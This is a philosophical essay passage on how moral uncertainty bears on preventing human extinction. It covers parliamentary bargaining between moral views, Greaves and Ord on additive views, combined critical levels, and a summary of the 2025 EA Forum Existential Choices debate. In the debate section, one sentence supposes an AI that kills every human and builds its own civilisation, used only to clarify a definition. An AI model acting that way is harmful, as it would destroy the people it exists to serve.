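The last row shows what each group can expect if the delegates fail to agree and a lottery weighted by credence picks one group to decide. Delegates for the total view would choose the refuge, those for the person-affecting view would choose the treaty, and those for the suffering-focused view would choose the safeguards. The treaty is the only effort that gives each group more than it can expect from the lottery, so all three have reason to agree on it.

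Expected value also favours the treaty if we treat the columns as using the same scale. If we multiply the suffering-focused numbers by a thousand, expected value favours the safeguards instead, but the treaty is still the only deal acceptable to everyone. Bargaining therefore fits Knutsson's advice to prevent extinction in ways that also make vast suffering less likely.

A simpler approach is to divide money in proportion to one's credence in each view. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, find this attractive in many cases and note that some philanthropists already do something like it. If Maya had $100, she would spend $60 on the best effort according to the total view and $20 on the best according to each of the other views. But she might then pay for a refuge and also for work to make up for the harm she expects the refuge to do. Plant (2022),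 in *Wheeling and dealing*, explores a version in which an imagined agent for each theory gets a share of the resources and can trade with the others. The agents could then pool their money for the treaty instead.

Bargaining is less helpful for deciding whether survival is good at all. When the only options are survival and extinction, the suffering-focused delegates lose whatever the others gain, so the two sides have no deal to make. If they fall back on a lottery, humanity gets an 80% chance of survival, and hardly anyone would want to decide the question by chance.

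The result can also change with the fallback, or with the range of decisions the delegates consider together. If they bargained over many decisions at once, those who oppose refuges might accept one in return for more spending on safeguards. Giving each theory resources in proportion to its credence is a substantive assumption, and someone who thinks theories with more at stake should have more influence could reject it.

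### Why additive views outweigh averaging ones

On additive views, such as the total view, each life adds its own amount to the value of the outcome. Greaves and Ord show that if we combine moral views by expected value, additive views tend to outweigh averaging and person-affecting views when populations are large, even if we think additive views are unlikely to be right.

Suppose N people live at an average welfare of 10, and we can add one person at 5. This is a gain of 5 on the total view but a loss on the average view, because the average falls by 5 / (N + 1). With nine people the average falls by 0.5, but with ten billion it falls by only about half a billionth.

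Now suppose we have a credence of 0.01 in the total view and 0.99 in the average view, and count one unit of average welfare as k units of total welfare. Adding the person has positive expected value if

0.01 × 5 > 0.99 × k × 5 / (N + 1),

which is true once N is larger than about 99k. If k is 1, about a hundred people are enough. If k is a million, it takes about 99 million people, which is still far fewer than are alive today. This reverses the thought behind variable-value views, that extra people matter more when the population is small.

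If we weight each moral view by our credence in it, even a small credence in the total view can decide whether a risk of extinction is worth taking. Suppose an action would make each of 8 billion living people better off by one unit but add a 0.1% chance that no further generations exist. If there would otherwise be 10^14 future people with 10 units of welfare each, the expected loss on the total view is 0.001 × 10^15 = 10^12, against a gain of 8 × 10^9 for the living. On a view that counts only living people, there is only the gain. The action then has lower expected value than not acting if our credence in the total view is above 0.8%. If there would be 10^24 future people, a credence of one in a trillion is enough.

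The general result assumes that the exchange rate between views, k, does not change with the size of the population. But in a population of N people, giving everyone one more unit raises the average by 1 and the total by N. If we set k so that the average and total views value that improvement equally, k equals N, so it grows with the population. Adding the person at 5 then counts as a loss of nearly 5 on the average view however large the population is, and a credence of 0.01 in the total view is no longer enough for it to determine the combined verdict. Mogensen points out that the result also fails if we normalise over just two options, because neither view can then have more at stake than the other.

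Even if the assumption holds, the result does not necessarily favour survival. Many suffering-focused views are also additive, so their stakes grow with the population too, as the critique of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's essay emphasises. Suppose the future in Maya's example were a million times larger, with the same mix of happiness and suffering. The total view would value survival at +100 million, the suffering-focused view at minus X million, and the person-affecting view still at +1. The value of X above which survival is no longer better would fall only from 301 to almost exactly 300. The larger population makes the person-affecting view irrelevant but barely changes the conflict between the other two.

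Uncertainty about how to measure inequality can also count against survival for this reason. Someone may favour the Gini coefficient but have some credence in the sum of differences, which becomes enormous if the future is long. Mogensen notes that if the exchange rate between the two measures is fixed, the sum will outweigh the Gini coefficient in a large enough population.

Greaves and Ord set aside views that leave some outcomes unranked or rank them in a circle, so their result does not cover greedy neutrality or many other versions of the procreation asymmetry. They also acknowledge that using expected value for moral uncertainty leads to conclusions much like the repugnant conclusion, and they have some sympathy with readers who reject this approach for that reason.

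### A combined critical level

Uncertainty between two additive views can make a mildly good future count as bad. Suppose we have a credence of p in the total view and 1 − p in a critical-level view with critical level c. For N people with average welfare w, the expected value is

p × N × w + (1 − p) × N × (w − c) = N × (w − (1 − p) × c).

This is the formula for a critical-level view with a critical level of (1 − p) × c. If p is 0.6 and c is 5, that level is 0.4 × 5 = 2. Ten billion people at +1 are then worth −10 billion, although their lives are worth living and are worth +10 billion on the total view. Their existence would count as good only if the credence in the total view were above 0.8.

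The two views' scales are easier to match here than in Maya's case, because both views agree on the size of every improvement that leaves the number of people unchanged. Mogensen finds the result somewhat disturbing, because he thinks most lives would fall well below the most plausible positive critical level.

He also argues that the range of plausible views is lopsided. He knows of no plausible additive view with a critical level below zero, and of none on which inequality is good in itself. MacAskill, Ord and Bykvist similarly say that no reasonable view makes relieving suffering less important than promoting happiness. Uncertainty about such questions can therefore only lower our estimate of the future's value. But other questions are lopsided in the opposite direction. Some people think humanity's existence is valuable in itself, and far fewer think it is bad in itself, so uncertainty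 about Frick's view probably favours survival.

The average view could also offset the critical-level view if most other lives in the universe have been bad, but this too depends on how we compare the two views' scales.

Uncertainty about how to treat risk can also make people more cautious. Buchak thinks we should choose very cautiously for future people, and Mogensen knows of nobody who thinks we should seek risk on their behalf. Someone who averages the verdicts of expected value and a cautious theory will therefore be somewhat averse to risk, even if they are fairly sure that expected value is right. In Pettigrew's model, though, this makes little difference. Survival is worth +99.1 trillion on expected value and −1.1 trillion on the cautious theory with a power of 1.5, so the average favours extinction only if our credence in the cautious theory is above about 98.9%.

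A theory that permits caution but doesn't require it has even less influence. Such a theory allows following expected value, and the ordinary theory requires it, so someone unsure which is right can follow expected value without violating either.

### Does moral uncertainty favour survival?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz say that moral uncertainty supports reducing extinction risk. The critique of their essay argues that this depends on which view a person starts from. Adopting Maya's credences gives survival a value of 60.2 − 0.2X, which is higher than the −X assigned by someone certain of the suffering-focused view but lower than the +100 assigned by someone certain of the total view. Most people in the debate start closer to the total view, so the critique concludes that taking moral uncertainty seriously should generally make them less enthusiastic about preventing extinction.

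The estimate does fall, but it can still be positive. If X is 35, survival is worth +53.2 to Maya, which is much less than 100 but still clearly good.

Other kinds of moral theory do not settle the matter either. A duty-based theory may strictly forbid causing extinction without requiring people to spend their careers preventing it. Ord argues that we should not let the legacy of past generations end with us. The critique replies that this legacy includes atrocities, and that we may owe more to their victims than to ancestors who wanted humanity to continue. Appeals to virtue can also support either side. Protecting future generations may be prudent and loving, but creating them despite a risk of terrible suffering may be callous or reckless.

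The deeper difficulty is that Maya has to choose her credences and scales by judgement. Suppose X is 100. With her original credences, survival is worth +40.2. If she changes them to 0.3 in the total view, 0.2 in the person-affecting view and 0.5 in the suffering-focused view, it is worth 30 + 0.2 − 50 = −19.8. The very repugnant conclusion may be a good reason to take suffering-focused views seriously, but it doesn't determine whether her credence in them should be 0.2 or 0.5. Common opinion doesn't settle this either, because many people may hold a view for poor reasons.

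So moral uncertainty by itself supports neither side. It gives the strongest support to efforts like the treaty in Maya's parliament, which are good on every view she takes seriously, so she doesn't need to decide exactly how likely each view is to be right.

### The Existential Choices debate

The EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* shows how some people weigh these questions in practice. The forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. From 17 to 23 March 2025, its users debated whether the next available person or donation would do more good by reducing the chance of extinction than by improving the futures in which we survive.

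Users placed themselves on an axis from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The organiser's round-up, *Best of*, shows the final vote as an image but gives no overall figures. Many people explained their positions in *Discussion Thread* (Tremlett 2025). Among 21 highly rated comments that displayed a vote, 15 leaned towards improving futures and six towards preventing extinction. People who comment may differ from those who only vote, so this count is a weak guide to the full result. A vote for improving futures doesn't imply that survival is bad, because the question was about priorities.

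The wording affected the votes too. "Our" extinction meant the end of all intelligent life originating on Earth, so an AI that killed every human and built its own civilisation might not count as extinction. On this definition, much AI safety work falls under improving futures, and at least one participant said they had ignored the definition when voting. Matthew Barnett thought all such life was extremely unlikely to go extinct in the next few decades, so he favoured work on a good transition to artificial life.

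Many who favoured preventing extinction doubted that anyone could improve the distant future on purpose. Tremlett also appealed to moral uncertainty, arguing that a vision of the future which seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably seem bad today, whereas most moral frameworks recommend preventing extinction. Ozzie Gooen worried that improving the future could turn into a contest between values, because securing 5% more of the universe for utilitarian aims would leave 5% less for everyone else.

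On the other side, Michael St Jules saw no value in creating future beings for their own sake. But if humanity survives, an astronomical number of them could exist, and their lives could be better or worse, so he gave priority to improving those lives. Several others feared that the future would contain more suffering than happiness, especially if people treated digital minds as they now treat farmed animals.

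In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill argued that improving futures is also far more neglected than preventing extinction. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million, which implies that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all. But almost nobody is willing to pay to ensure that resources outside the solar system are put to their best use. Other participants objected that the government's figure is meant for much smaller decisions. Mogensen replied to MacAskill that changes in people's values, unlike extinction, may not last.

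Some participants rejected the choice. A user called jackva argued that few efforts belong clearly to one side, and that publicly weighing extinction against other problems could alienate potential allies. Darren McKee gave the example of promoting democracy, which could both reduce the risk of extinction and improve the future. David Mathers wrote that he had no idea which was better, and DiGiovanni called this the most honest answer from an impartial point of view.
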